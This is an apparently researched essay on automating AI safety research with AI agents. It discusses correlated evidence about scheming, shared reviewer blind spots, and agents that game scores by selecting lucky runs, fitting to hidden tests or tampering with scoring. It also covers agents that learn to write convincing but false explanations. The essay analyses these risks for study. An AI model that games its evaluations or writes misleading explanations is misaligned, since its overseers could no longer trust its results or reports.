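Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model is safe, but all assume the persona account of how models behave. Suppose a developer starts with a 50% estimate that the model is scheming, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024, and the probability of scheming is about 0.1%. But suppose there is still a 20% chance that the persona account is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence. The probability of scheming is then about 10%, a hundred times as high, even if the agents made no mistake in any paper.

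The same problem affects reviewers. Suppose each of ten checks misses a given fault 30% of the time. If the checks are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is:

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006, or about 6 in a million

If ten checks all miss the same 30% of faults, nine of them add nothing. Even a small shared blind spot limits how much extra checks can help. If all ten miss the same 5% of faults but are otherwise independent, at least 5% of faults will get through however many similar checks the developer adds.

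In Chen and colleagues' study, one model, Claude Opus 4.8, proposed the methods, approved the code and later reviewed suspected cheating. Agents running on the same model also tend to settle on the same ideas, as they did in both of Anthropic's experiments. A reviewer model from another company may catch more problems, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite evidence that a reviewer's ability matters as much as its independence. Experts from one field also share training and assumptions, so their checks aren't fully independent either.

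A different kind of check, such as an experiment that retrains a model, should help more than another reader. The experiment can fail for many reasons, but the persuasiveness of the paper won't affect its result.

### Three risks in automated safety training

Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to judge. They also name three ways AI could fail to make another AI safer.

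Some failures have no benchmark, because they are new or were too rare in weaker models for anyone to build one. The agents would then have no score to improve. Emergent misalignment was once such a failure. New failures are also the ones developers most need explained, since they have no list of fixes to try.

Feedback may also become slow. The agents in the study trained a small model for about 30 minutes per attempt. More serious failures might appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, and researchers might need many such runs to measure them. If each attempt took two days, five agents would need 60 days to make the roughly 150 attempts they made on a typical failure in the study. Chen and colleagues worry that safety would then improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

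The third risk is that the automated researcher games its scores. The agents in the study did not try hard to hide their cheating. A more determined agent could select lucky runs, fit its method to the hidden tests or tamper with the scoring.

### The case for relying on results

Chen and colleagues mainly reply to Bowkis and colleagues that the danger comes from relying on human judgement, which their experiment mostly avoids. They use a benchmark to test whether a fix works, so nobody has to trust the agent's reasoning. If a model stops obeying hidden instructions in documents it has never seen, the fix has worked even if the theory of why the model used to obey them is wrong.

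This is a good argument for using automated research to find methods, but not for trusting its explanations. People still have to decide whether the benchmark measures the right thing. The best method for deception achieved much less in the separate audit than on its benchmarks.

Wen and colleagues add that they have so far spent far less time understanding and verifying their agents' methods than they would have needed to invent them. They give no measured times, however, and how long a check takes depends on its purpose. A researcher can understand what the Overlap Density method does by reading a page of code, but would have to run a new experiment to find out whether it works for the stated reason.

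Agents also keep fuller records than people do. Researchers usually publish what worked and leave out the promising ideas that failed, whereas an agent's log contains every negative result and abandoned setting by default. Wen and colleagues suggest that other researchers could search these logs to avoid repeating the same failures. They stored the important logs outside the agents' workspaces so that the agents couldn't delete them by accident.

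Such records clearly helped Luo and colleagues' automatic auditor, although it was still wrong in about a quarter of cases. A complete record of an agent's actions may still not fully explain why it took them, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. Even so, few human research projects leave outsiders this much to examine.

### Methods that nobody understands

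Wen and colleagues say people can still understand their agents' methods, which use familiar ideas from statistics and information theory. They expect this to change if developers reward agents only for results. The rewards would then not favour methods that people can follow, and scores could keep improving without researchers learning why the methods work.

Two studies provide early measurements of this risk. In the weak-to-strong experiment, the methods became more complex at first, then their complexity levelled off while their scores kept rising. In Chen and colleagues' study, complexity rose as the work went on for all ten failures, but among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score was weaker or even reversed. Agents may therefore have been adding parts that helped little. If so, developers could ask for simpler methods without lowering scores much.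 Claude models gave the main complexity ratings in both studies, and people may find a method complex even if Claude rated it as simple.

Wen and colleagues propose legibility training, which would reward agents for work that people can understand and check. They don't describe how to do it, and the choice of reward would be critical. If agents are rewarded when reviewers find an explanation clear and convincing, they may learn to write convincing explanations for false claims. Bowkis and colleagues warn about this pressure. *Autonomous Research Agents* reports that automated reviewers already inflate the scores of papers written by language models and mark down statements that point out risks. Using such reviewers in training could therefore teach agents to leave out caveats.

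A safer reward would depend on how well a reader can use the explanation to make predictions. Bowkis and colleagues suggest something similar for large collections of research. An agent would condense the collection into a few new studies and be scored on how well a separate agent could use them to predict the conclusions of the other studies. For a single training explanation, a person could use it to predict the result of an ablation that nobody has run yet. A vague explanation would be of little help, however well written, and a clear but false one would often lead to a wrong prediction.
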